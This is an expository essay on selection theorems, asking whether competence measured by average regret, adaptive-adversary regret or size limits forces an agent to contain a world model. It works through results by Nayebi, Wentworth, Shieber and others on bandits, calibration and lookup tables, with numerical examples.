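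If the ticket's chance is always 0.5, the gambler needs only one bit of memory, for whether there were at least five heads. But the gambler has to remember the number of heads, h, if the chance can be any number between 0 and 1. A gambler whose memory didn't distinguish six heads from seven would make the same choice in both cases when offered a ticket with a chance of 0.68, although the coin is the better bet only after seven. The order of the tosses never matters, so the 512 possible sequences reduce to ten values worth storing, one for each possible posterior.

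Wentworth proves in general that the summary M must contain exactly the posterior, in some encoding, if four conditions hold. The system makes optimal decisions, receives information in more than one round, and stores as little as it can without giving up optimality. There must also be, for any two sets of data with different posteriors, at least one game in which the best choices differ. A commenter added that Y usually has to provide new information, since otherwise the system could work out its answers in advance and store those instead.

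This theorem's premise is about an average, since expected utility averages over the states of the world and the games, but the average must be the best possible. Even a tiny loss would make a system suboptimal, so a single game is enough to separate two posteriors, even if it comes up once in a million times. Once we tolerate some regret, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, if 99% of the lottery tickets have a chance of 0.5, the gambler with one bit of memory plays perfectly on those and has an average regret of at most 0.01. For systems that are good but not optimal, we need to know how a given amount of regret constrains their internal structure.

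### From regret to wrong bets

Nayebi answers this by turning prediction into a choice between two bets, L and R. Let u_L and u_R be their chances of success, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. The agent may randomise, so w can be anything from 0 to 1. Its regret is then:

```
regret = w · |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R)
```

In most of Nayebi's tests exactly one of the bets will win, so u_R = 1 − u_L. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the better bet's chance exceeds one half. The formula becomes:

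```
regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)
```

For example, suppose the better bet wins 80% of the time and the agent picks the worse one 10% of the time. The margin is 0.3 and the regret is 0.1 × 1.2/1.6 = 0.075. A direct calculation gives the same regret, because the agent wins with probability 0.74 when it could have won with probability 0.8, and 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075.

If we consider only bets with a margin of at least γ, the probability w of a wrong bet is at most regret/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.25, the better bet wins at least three times in four, c(γ) is 2/3, and w is at most 1.5 times the regret. The lemma gives almost no information about bets that are nearly coin flips, because at a margin of 0.01 an agent could choose wrongly every time and still have a regret below 0.04.

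The lemma works with a premise about average regret because, for a given margin, regret is proportional to w. A limit on the average regret over many bets therefore also limits how often the agent bets wrongly on those that aren't close to coin flips, without requiring any individual bet to go well.

### Recovering the transition probabilities

Nayebi's Theorem 1 applies the lemma to the diagnostic goals of Richens and colleagues, with n attempts at each transition and a threshold of k arrivals. The premise is that the agent's mean regret is at most δ̄ when the examiner draws s, a, s′ and k uniformly. The average covers only the diagnostic goals, so an agent cannot improve it by doing well on the many goals that reveal nothing about p.

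The examiner's estimate uses the answers at every threshold. Let q_k be the probability that the agent bets on "at most k". An optimal agent switches to this bet at the median number of arrivals, so adding up 1 − q_k over all thresholds gives the median, and the estimate is:

```
p̂ = ( (1 − q_0) + (1 − q_1) + … + (1 − q_n) − 1/2 ) / n,   moved to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range
```

One wrong answer changes this estimate by only 1/n. The agent described earlier handled every threshold correctly except k = 2, with p = 0.3 and 50 attempts. Stopping at the first switch gave an estimate of 0.04, whereas Nayebi's formula gives 0.27.

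To bound the error, Nayebi divides the thresholds into two groups. Close to the median the two bets are almost equally good and the lemma is of no use, so he allows for the agent betting wrongly at every one of these thresholds. There are at most about 2t√(np(1 − p)) + 2 of them, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, where t depends on γ. At all the other thresholds the margin is at least γ, and the lemma limits the expected number of wrong bets to the total regret divided by c(γ). Dividing by n and averaging over all transitions gives:

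```
mean |p̂ − p|  ≤  t/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + (a term of order 1/n),    where t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) )
```

With γ = 0.25, n = 400 and δ̄ = 0.02, t is √3 and the first term is 1.732/20, or about 0.087. The second is 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03. Their sum is 0.117, and the steps of the proof show that the remaining term adds at most about 0.009. γ is a free choice in the proof, not a property of the agent. The best choice here, about 0.18, lowers the sum only to 0.111.

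The first term shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the second does not, so an average regret of 0.02 leaves room for an average error of about 0.02 however long the goals are. In the worst-case theorem, any fixed tolerance below 1 forces the error towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent with only an average guarantee can therefore be permanently wrong about a few transitions that a worst-case guarantee would require it to handle tolerably.

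The recovered model is also causal only in a limited sense. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention on the environment, the model predicts what each action would bring about, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. In Nayebi's example, there are two actions, and a hidden fair coin determines the next state. In one version of the environment the action makes no difference, and in the other the second action reverses the result. Both actions give even odds in both versions, so no bet on the odds could distinguish the two versions. But if the agent took the first action and the next state was 1, the second action would also have led to 1 in the first version, and to 0 in the second.

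### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent that receives only observations may be unable to tell several hidden states apart, and its choices then no longer depend on a single transition probability. Nayebi therefore tests the agent's predictions of future observations. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event, such as turning left twice and then seeing a door. Given its history, the agent reports whether it expects the event. The environment then carries out the actions automatically, and the agent succeeds if its report was right. The premise bounds the agent's mean regret over some distribution of histories and tests.

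The lemma implies that such an agent must usually be right about events whose odds are not close to even. If half of all draws have a margin of at least 0.25 and the mean regret is 0.02, the agent's report is wrong on at most 6% of those draws. Nayebi uses the term "predictive world model" for any internal mechanism that is sufficient to determine these probabilities at least approximately.

However, the bets are at even odds, so even perfect play reveals only which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is. The gambler needed only one bit for the same reason, since every ticket had a chance of 0.5. Proposition 1 proves this limit with two small environments. Both begin with the same observation, and afterwards the agent sees either only 0s or only 1s, whatever it does. If the chance of 0s is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, the best report on every possible test is the same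 in both, because it depends only on 0s being more likely than 1s.

The remedy is also the same as the gambler's, namely to vary the lottery. In Theorem 3 the agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a ticket with a known chance λ, for K evenly spaced values of λ. The examiner estimates p by the average probability with which the agent prefers the event to the ticket. If the mean regret over all these choices is at most δ̄, then:

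```
mean (p̂ − p)²  ≤  2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)
```

With one ticket and no regret, the bound is 1/4, which corresponds to a typical error of one half. The bound is therefore useless in this case, in agreement with Proposition 1. With ten tickets, the typical error is at most 0.05 if there is no regret, but it can be as large as 0.21 if the regret is 0.02. In that case, adding more tickets barely reduces the error.

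To get a reasonably accurate probability out of an agent in this way, the examiner needs the agent's average regret to be very low, because misjudging a probability barely lowers the agent's chance of winning. Suppose an agent acts as if p were higher than it is by e. It makes a mistake only when the ticket's chance of winning lies between p and p + e, and each mistake lowers its own chance of winning by e/2 on average. If the tickets' chances are evenly spread, the average loss over all tickets is e²/2, which is only 0.02 for e = 0.2.

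(Theorem 3 recovers predictions one history and one test at a time. Under further assumptions, including that the predictions change linearly with each new observation, Nayebi can also recover the rule by which they change.)

Theorem 5 gives a lower bound on the average regret of an agent that merges two histories in memory, and so bets the same way after both. If an event has a chance of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other, the probabilities of a wrong bet in the two cases add up to 1, and the mean regret over the pair is at least 1/3. So if a fraction f of all draws consist of a merged pair and a test of this kind, the mean regret is at least f/3. For an agent with a mean regret of 0.02, such draws can make up at most 6% of the total.

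Nayebi's result does for imperfect agents roughly what Wentworth's theorem does for optimal ones. It is weaker in that it does not limit what else the memory contains. Wentworth's system stores exactly the posterior because storing more is penalized, whereas Nayebi's agent might remember everything it has seen. But Nayebi's result weakens only gradually as regret increases, and an examiner can calculate how much merging a measured amount of regret allows.

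### Narrow rules that pass

Under the assumptions so far, an agent can achieve low regret by always making the same bet. If 98% of the tests concern events that are certain not to happen, an agent that always bets against the event has an average regret of at most 0.02 without distinguishing any history from any other. Nayebi recognises this as a new form of the constant policy in the good regulator theorem. To exclude it, he assumes that the evaluation is non-degenerate, meaning that at least a fraction η of the draws favour each answer by a margin of γ or more. A constant bet then has a regret of at least η·c(γ). With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.25, this is 0.13, so the constant bet fails a test with a tolerance of 0.02.

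Nayebi makes this assumption for the partially observed case. Theorem 1 does not include it, and an agent that always makes the same bet can satisfy that theorem's premise. In an environment with 50 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1 for any state and action, so the average transition probability is 0.02. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is therefore usually right. Its regret at each threshold is no more than the chance of exceeding k arrivals, and over all thresholds these chances add up to np, the expected number of arrivals. Averaged over thresholds and transitions, its regret is therefore below 0.02. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can complete the n attempts by wandering at random.

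The examiner's formula then assigns a probability of 0 to every transition, so the resulting model contains no information about the environment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an all-zero model has a mean error of exactly 0.02 in this environment and the bound permitted 0.117. But even an average regret as low as 0.02 can be worthless as evidence when there are many states. The theorem can guarantee something better than an all-zero model only if the tolerated regret is below one divided by the number of states, and in practice well below it.

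Non-degeneracy also permits rules that are only slightly less crude. Suppose half the tests concern events that nearly always happen and half concern events that almost never do, whatever the history. An agent can pass by memorising one answer for each test. It has learned something about the world, but only base rates, and it needs no memory of its own history. Ruling this out requires tests whose right answers change with the history, as in Theorem 5.

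Even with a good evaluation, the recovered model is accurate only on average. A mean error of 0.117 is compatible with nearly a quarter of the estimated probabilities being wrong by one half. A low-regret agent could also have an excellent model of everything except some rare hazard. In Nayebi's result for tests that come in blocks, the limit on merged histories within a block is inversely proportional to the block's share of the tests, so the guarantee weakens quickly for rarely tested blocks. If one block makes up 1% of the tests and the overall regret is 0.02, the formula (with γ = 0.25) gives an upper limit of 6 on the fraction of conflicts in that block, which is uninformative because a fraction cannot exceed 1. Testing the block more often would restore the guarantee, but the examiner would have to know already that the block mattered.

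### Prediction questions in disguise

A sceptic might say that these theorems assume what they set out to prove. We ask the agent a series of questions about what will happen next, and conclude from its good answers that it can predict this. Harwood and colleagues similarly find the goals that Richens and colleagues use unnatural, and describe success at them as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Nayebi's tests under partial observability are even more open to the objection, since the agent only has to report a prediction.

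Interpretability researchers sometimes test for a world model by altering an agent's internal representations and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues object that this is nearly circular, because requiring sensible behaviour under such alterations is close to assuming that the agent has a causal world model. One could make a similar objection to requiring low regret on bets about transitions.

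Nayebi replies that necessity is relative to the task family, so different tests select for different structure. No theorem could show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals test. This seems right, and it applies equally to the worst-case theorems, where myopic goals revealed nothing about the environment even to an examiner who knew that the agent was optimal. The theorems also go beyond the circular version. An agent that makes the best bet at every threshold has, almost by definition, encoded the probability. But it isn't obvious how much an agent must have encoded if it makes some of those bets badly, or that its memory must distinguish two histories.

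The reply does, however, depend on whether the tasks people care about contain bets like these. To some extent they do. The maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and the two plans have different chances of success. The first version of Nayebi's lemma covers this case because it doesn't require that exactly one of the options succeed. If the repair works 60% of the time and fetching the engineer works 50% of the time, a robot that always fetches the engineer has a regret of 0.17. A robot with low average regret over many such choices must usually know which plan is better.

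But one choice shows only which option the robot ranks higher, just as a bet at even odds shows only which outcome the bettor thinks is more likely. To find out what the robot's policy implies about the 60%, an examiner would have to see it choose between the same repair and alternatives with various known chances of success. The robot might face enough of these choices by accident over a long and varied working life, but whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled from the theorems.

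### What one ordinary goal reveals

Harwood and colleagues use the standard kind of goal in reinforcement learning rather than specially constructed goals. Their agent maximises a single reward that depends on its current state, and the only restriction is that at least two states have different rewards. The optimal policy then carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

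The proof relies on a symmetry. If two policies differ only in one state, where the first takes action a and the second takes action b, then exchanging the effects of a and b in that state turns any environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is. The exchange preserves volume in the space of possible environments, so the two policies are optimal in equally large regions. The same argument works for any pair of policies, and environments with more than one optimal policy have zero volume. The policies therefore divide the space into equal parts, as the count of bits requires. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period (under mild conditions) or long-run average reward.

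The result requires the agent's regret to be exactly 0 in whatever environment it is in, so it doesn't use the premise of success on average. The average in the result is over the observer's uniform prior on environments. The theorem does not cover an agent with small positive regret, which might choose wrongly in states that it seldom visits or where its actions have similar effects.

The uniform prior makes every action equally likely to be the best one in any given state. Harwood and colleagues show that other priors also work, provided that relabelling the actions leaves them unchanged. Real environments often lack this symmetry, because some actions, such as staying on the road, are nearly always right. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, and that the same action is best in each state with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The optimal policy then carries about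 0.8 bits of information about the environment, compared with 10 bits under the uniform prior. A rule that always takes the favoured action would be optimal in about 90% of these environments, yet it would carry no information about any of them.

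## The case for requiring success against an adversary that adapts

An opponent who wants a system to fail will look for the rare failures that an averaged test can miss. Attacks on strong Go programs have worked this way, steering them into positions they handle badly. If a system keeps succeeding against such an opponent, it may seem that the system must understand both its world and its opponent.

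### A thermostat with enemies

Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who wanted a thermostat to withstand a hostile civilisation, argues for this conclusion in the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. To hold a distant quantity steady, a system has to control the chain of causes leading to it and offset everything else that acts on it. Ruthenis thinks both tasks require predicting the world's effects and counteracting them in advance, and counts any process that does this as a world model by definition. Ruthenis argues that the system also needs search because the attacks keep changing. A system with limited memory and computing power will often meet attacks it has never seen, so it needs a general method for extracting solutions from its world model.

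An ordinary thermostat switches the heater on when its sensor reads below 20 degrees. An adversary could hold a candle under the sensor, and the heater would stay off while the room froze. If the designers shielded the sensor, the adversary could cut the power, and if they added a generator, the adversary could block the fuel. Each fix deals with one attack, and the adversary can then think of another.

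The same weakness affects Alex Flint's example of a program that takes over computers through an undisclosed flaw. Adam Jermyn replied that once someone had patched the flaw, an agent with a world model and the ability to plan could find others. He made a similar point about another of Flint's examples, a pathogen that "steers" a whole population towards coughing. Immunity and vaccines will stop the pathogen if it doesn't evolve.

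A pathogen that does evolve is harder to dismiss. Flint also described a computer that deploys simple robots, checks each day which collected the most of some resource, and deploys more like those. If an enemy learned to block one design, the computer might eventually find another, yet it has no obvious world model or planning process. In a second version, the computer trains a model to predict how each design will perform and searches for designs with good predictions. This version clearly has a model and a search, but Flint added them only to make the process faster. So an adaptive opponent seems to force a system to keep producing new responses, but whether the system needs a separate model to do this may depend on how quickly the attacks change.

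Ruthenis acknowledged that the argument requires the system to be exposed to the world. A system behind an event horizon could use simple heuristics to deal with the few influences that remained. Strength can also make up for a lack of understanding. If the enemies could only open windows, and the heater could cope with every window open at once, the ordinary thermostat would hold its temperature no matter which windows they opened or when. Jermyn made a similar point about Flint's example of a nuclear bomb, which reliably reaches its end state because almost nothing can withstand that much energy.

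### Questions that nobody could prepare for

In a Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. The philosopher Ned Block objected that a lookup table could pass by storing a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, answers Block with an idea from computer science.

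In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim by asking questions that the prover cannot foresee. Suppose the claim is that two large networks are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the drawing and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

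Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. If a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would do so in more than 75% of k conversations drawn at random by a judge would be below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A table could pass only if it covered a large part of all possible conversations, and Shieber estimates that even a table that filled the storage capacity of the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

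The questions must be secret as well as random. A judge who keeps to topics the machine handles well can produce an impressive transcript that proves nothing, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo".

But the bounds in this calculation assume independent, uniform draws, so the judge is not really an adversary. The premise is about average-case competence, and the machine may fail in almost a quarter of the conversations. Shieber notes that a real judge would base new questions on earlier answers, which could in theory reduce the error rate dramatically, but he does not calculate by how much. His bounds therefore support unpredictable questioning more than adaptive questioning.

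Shieber also discusses a case of Block's in which adaptive opponents reveal nothing about a player. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and copies each one's moves to the other board. Both boards show the same game, so Jones always scores one point out of two. His opponents are extremely good at responding to his moves, but he needs no understanding of chess because they are really playing each other.

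### Choosing in advance and reacting during play

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) call an opponent "oblivious" if the loss in each round depends only on the player's current action, and "adaptive" if the loss may also depend on the player's earlier actions.

If a policy is deterministic and the opponent knows it, an oblivious opponent can do as much damage as an adaptive one. Before play starts, the opponent runs a copy of the policy, choosing each new condition based on the copy's actions so far, and records the conditions in a fixed list. When the opponent uses this list in the real run, the policy repeats the copy's actions and incurs the same losses. Watching the real run would help the opponent only if chance events in the environment made that run differ from the simulated one.

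Randomisation breaks this equivalence, because the opponent can no longer work out the agent's moves in advance. Suppose a courier must cross a river once a day for ten days, using one of two bridges, and an opponent closes one bridge each day. The courier tosses a coin to choose a bridge on the first day and then uses the same bridge every day. An opponent who has to schedule the closures in advance will stop the courier on five days on average, whatever the schedule. An opponent who sees each day's choice before deciding the next day's closure will stop the courier on the first day half the time and on all nine remaining days, for an average of 9.5 days.

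If the courier instead tosses a new coin every morning, each opponent stops five crossings on average, because past crossings don't help the watcher predict the next toss. Randomising protects a policy from an adaptive opponent only to the extent that the opponent can't use the policy's earlier actions to predict later ones.

### Coin tosses and running totals

The courier is in effect playing matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing the coin wins each round with probability one half against any opponent, including one who has read the policy and seen every earlier round. One half is also the value of the game, which by the minimax theorem is the highest probability of winning that any policy can guarantee. So a policy that has no memory and no model of the opponent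 can give the best possible guarantee against an adaptive adversary.

Against an opponent who always shows heads, however, a better player would win every round. One way to account for this is to compare a policy's total loss with that of the best single option in hindsight. The Hedge algorithm does well by this standard whatever the opponent does. After each round, it adds the loss each option would have had, on a scale from 0 to 1, to that option's running total L. It then picks each option with probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where η is a small positive number, so options with lower totals are more likely.

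To see why this works, let W be the sum of e^(−ηL) over all N options. At the start W is N, and at the end it is at least e^(−ηL_best), since the best option alone contributes that much. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is ℓ, a standard inequality shows that W is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Combining these facts over T rounds and taking logarithms gives:

```
L_Hedge − L_best  ≤  (ln N)/η + ηT/8  =  √( (T/2)·ln N ),    with η = √( 8·ln N / T )
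```

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound on Hedge's regret is about 107, or 0.011 a round. It holds however the losses are produced, even if an opponent chooses them after watching every earlier round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, point out that algorithms of this type depend only on the past utilities of the options. Hedge needs only ten numbers, one for each option, and none of them describes how the opponent chooses.

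The comparison with the best single option is not very demanding, though. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails for 10,000 rounds. A player who always chose heads, or always chose tails, would match 5,000 times. Hedge matches about 4,970 times, so its regret is only about 30, but a player who noticed the pattern would match every time.

If we added a third option, "the opposite of what the opponent showed last", Hedge would soon give it the most weight. How much a policy must learn about its opponent therefore depends on which alternatives we compare it with.

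### Forecasting without knowledge

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) studies a game in which Nature picks a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a forecasting algorithm.

If the forecaster cannot randomise, Nature can defeat it by making it rain on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Nature can choose this weather in advance because it can work out what a deterministic forecaster will announce.

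A forecaster who can randomise can bring the forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence. For instance, the forecaster might toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. If Nature has to decide on the weather before the toss, it can no longer arrange for rain to follow the lower forecast and sun the higher one. If it makes rain more common overall, the forecaster can raise both numbers. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes Nature in this literature as an adaptive adversary who sees everything except the forecaster's randomisation. The calibration error of known strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

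Calibration doesn't measure most of what we would call knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasts for a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other is always 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. *Proper Calibeating*, by Foster and Hart (2026), splits this error into a calibration score and a "refinement" score, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones and accounts for all of the second forecast's error.

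*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that looks only at the forecasts and the outcomes and does not reject a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For each such test, there is a way to produce forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes. If the forecaster knew how Nature would randomise, announcing the true probabilities would pass, and a minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy passes without that knowledge. Shmaya proves that an ignorant expert can manipulate every Borel test, a class that includes practically any test one could write down.

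An examiner could instead compare the forecaster with a real expert, but an ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass this test too by using someone else's skill, as Jones did at the chessboards. One procedure that Foster and Hart analyse groups days by the expert's forecast and announces the average outcome so far in the current day's group. If the expert says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one, the procedure soon announces close to 100% and 0%. Its long-run squared error is no higher than the expert's refinement score, so it does at least as well as the expert.

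Foster and Hart also connect calibration with regret. If people choose the best action for each forecast, calibration guarantees that they will have almost no regret, whatever their bounded utilities. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 3 and getting wet costs 10. Someone who hears a calibrated forecast of "50%" every day should always carry the umbrella, at a cost of 3 a day. They have no regret, because never carrying it would cost 5 a day on average. But with a perfect forecast they would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of 1.5. Again, the guarantee only compares a person's behaviour with a fixed alternative, not with what a better-informed person could have done.

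### What the opponent would have done

The most important reply to these examples is about how we calculate regret. We find Hedge's regret by replacing its actions with a single fixed option while leaving the opponent's behaviour unchanged. This makes sense against an oblivious opponent, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue that it loses much of its meaning against an adaptive one, because it describes a situation in which the opponent reacts to the player's original actions even though the player is doing something else.

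Let x_t be the player's action in round t, and let f_t be the loss in that round as a function of all the actions so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose a different comparison, which they call policy regret. Leaving out the averaging over the player's random choices, the two kinds of regret are:

```
standard regret  =  Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t)  −  min over y of  Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)
policy regret    =  Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t)  −  min over y of  Σ f_t(y, …, y)
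```

Policy regret compares the player's loss with what it would have been if the player had chosen y from the beginning and the opponent had responded to that. Standard regret can even be gamed. If one action always provokes the opponent into making every option lose 1 in the next round, a player who keeps choosing it loses almost every round but has hardly any regret, because every alternative looks equally bad.

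The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. The player's points in each round are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a player who always cooperates gets 6,000 points, and one who always defects gets about 2,000. But in any single round, defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does in that round. The cooperator therefore has a standard regret of 4,000, and the defector has none. Their policy regrets are the reverse, zero for the cooperator and about 4,000 for the defector. Because Hedge favors the action that scores higher in each round, it switches to defection within a few hundred rounds and ends up with little more than 2,000 points, even though its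 guarantee on standard regret holds throughout.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that, against some opponents, any play with low standard regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. They doubt that this is common when opponents pursue their own interests. An algorithm is "stable" if a few recent observations change its behaviour only slightly. If both players use stable algorithms with low standard regret, both also have low policy regret. Multiplicative-weights algorithms such as Hedge are stable, but the copying opponent is not, because a single defection completely changes its next move.

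Requiring low policy regret does not by itself force modelling. One reason, given by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, is that no policy can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. An opponent could pick a first action that the player is fairly likely to take, and punish the player forever for taking it. With ten options, the opponent could punish every first action except the one the player is least likely to take. The player would then have at least a 90% chance of losing every later round, although playing the spared action every time would have lost none. As at the fork in Yamin and colleagues' grid, the player has to act before there is any evidence about what to do. A theorem that assumes low policy regret against every adaptive opponent would therefore apply to no policy.

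The second reason is that a simple algorithm is enough when the opponent's memory is limited. Arora, Dekel and Tewari make an ordinary learning algorithm repeat each action for a batch of rounds, then give it the average loss for the batch as if it were a single round. If the batch is longer than the opponent's memory, most of the batch shows how the opponent responds to that action in the long run. The algorithm doesn't need to know how long the opponent's memory is.

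They apply this to EXP3, a relative of Hedge that observes only the loss of the option it chose. With two options, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one move, batches of 75 rounds limit the policy regret to about 0.04 a round. Always defecting against the copying opponent gives a policy regret of 0.4 a round, so EXP3 has to cooperate in roughly nine batches out of ten. It does so by keeping a score for each option, without representing the fact that the opponent copies.

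### The comparison that could force modelling

A comparison with constant actions is too easy to satisfy, even when it takes the opponent's reactions into account. Suppose play is divided into blocks of ten rounds, and the player scores one point for each block in which their ten moves match the opponent's secret pattern of heads and tails. The pattern is never all heads or all tails, so a constant action scores nothing. A player who always shows heads therefore has a policy regret of 0 against all 1,022 possible patterns.

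The best policy for each lock earns a point in every block, and compared with it, always showing heads fails completely. To have a regret below one half against every lock, a policy must play the right pattern in more than half of the blocks on average, so its memory must come to distinguish the locks. This takes almost 10 bits of information about the opponent. A player can achieve this by trying the patterns one by one and then repeating whichever one earns a point. This player will miss at most 1,021 blocks, which is a regret of about 0.01 over 100,000 blocks.

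An adversarial premise therefore has to compare a policy with alternatives that respond to the particular opponent, and it has to account for how the opponent would react to them. The regret in the original definition of the adaptive-adversary premise does this, since it compares a policy with the best that any policy could do against an opponent following the same rule. In matching pennies, a coin-tosser has a regret of 0.5 against an opponent who always shows heads, but a regret of 0 against another coin-tosser, whom nobody can beat more than half the time. The coin-tosser's lack of a model thus shows up as regret against a predictable opponent but not against the most formidable one.

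The premise must also exclude opponents who punish a first mistake forever, or no policy will satisfy it. One way to do this is to limit the opponent's memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare their limit with Ryabko and Hutter's assumption that the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes.

Even then, the opponents have to differ in ways that require different responses. Suppose two players take turns placing identical coins on a round table without overlaps, and the first who has no room loses. The first player can put a coin in the exact centre and then answer every move with its mirror image through the centre. Whenever the opponent finds a free place, the opposite place is free too, so the first player always wins. This rule has a regret of 0 by every standard, however clever and adaptive the opponent is. The table's symmetry lets a simple rule succeed, as the connected walls do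 for the wall-follower.

The thermostat's survival against a hostile civilisation would therefore be good evidence of a world model only if different enemies required different defences, and the thermostat did nearly as well against each of them as a device built for that enemy. It would then have to learn something about the enemy it was facing. It might not need a general search process, since the lock-picker succeeds by trial and error on a single kind of problem. With patterns of 40 moves, there would be about a trillion possibilities, and trial and error would have almost no chance of success within 100,000 blocks. Neither would any other method, unless the opponent's reactions gave clues to the pattern that a better reasoner could use.

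## The case that competence implies structure only under a limit on size

All three competence premises concern only what a policy does. If there are finitely many steps and possible observations, one can copy any policy into a lookup table that lists each history and the action the policy would take after it. If the policy randomises, each history must include the policy's own past actions, and each row holds probabilities. The table has the same regret as the original in every environment, under every distribution and against every opponent who watches only its actions, so it satisfies every premise that the original satisfies. No theorem that assumes only competence over a finite run can conclude that a policy contains a search process, because the theorem would also apply to the table, which doesn't contain one.

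The size of a lookup table with one row for each possible observation history is a reason to think that a limit on memory or computation matters more than the choice between worst case and average. With binary observations and 50 steps, the last step alone needs 2^50 rows, about 10^15, and the earlier steps together need almost as many. If there are only two actions, each row takes one bit and the whole table takes about 280 terabytes, which a large laboratory could store. At 100 steps, the last step needs about 10^30 rows. If each observation has 256 possible values, even 50 steps need about 10^120 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A wall-following program, by contrast, needs the same few lines of code for any number of steps.

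### Block's machine and the speed of light

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used his table of sensible replies to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave the same way on every input, including inputs they never receive, and still differ in whether they are intelligent. Block claimed that some internal structures do not produce intelligence, not that only one does. If he is right, no premise about behaviour is enough to establish intelligence, however we measure success.

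Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings doing so. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that a friend whispers to him. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets conditions on the example. The table must be exhaustive, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and its makers may not fill it by having sentient beings act out a response to every input. If they did, one could attribute the intelligence to those beings, much as Garrabrant looked for agent-like architecture in a table's history.

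Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. Its size would certainly make it impractical to build. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on giant lookup tables, considers conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in a basic English of 850 words. There are 850^200 such strings of words, or about 10^586.

Shieber asked how long a conversation a table could cover under the laws of physics. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) repeats his earlier estimate, which used the age of the universe, and then shortens it to account for communication time. A machine that has to reply within a second cannot use memory more than half a light-second away. Doubling the permitted delay makes at most eight times as much space available, but doubling the conversation's length squares the number of possible conversations. *In support of behavioral tests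 of intelligence* (2015) explains his conclusion that a memorising machine could pass only tests lasting a few seconds at most.

Block's point about the concept of intelligence may still hold, since even an impossible machine can show that two concepts differ. But the agent-structure conjecture is about systems that somebody might build or train, so Shieber's argument is more relevant to it. A selection theorem could also use the same form of argument, in which competence over a large class and a limit on size together rule out one kind of mechanism.

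### How many right answers rule out a table

A post from February 2025, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, works out such a result for ordinary programs. It counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches the list for a match. The program may compress the entries, giving the common ones shorter codes, but it must still be able to tell them apart. Suppose there are m entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the i-th distinct entry occurs n_i times. A standard inequality from coding theory then gives the minimum length:

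```
minimum table length  =  Σ n_i · log₂(m / n_i)  bits
```

If all m entries are different, this is m·log₂ m bits. A program of a million bits (125 kilobytes) can therefore hold at most about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs. If it answers more inputs than that correctly, it is not a table. It may still compute a wrong function that agrees with the right one on every input tested. The post calls the result a very weak selection theorem.

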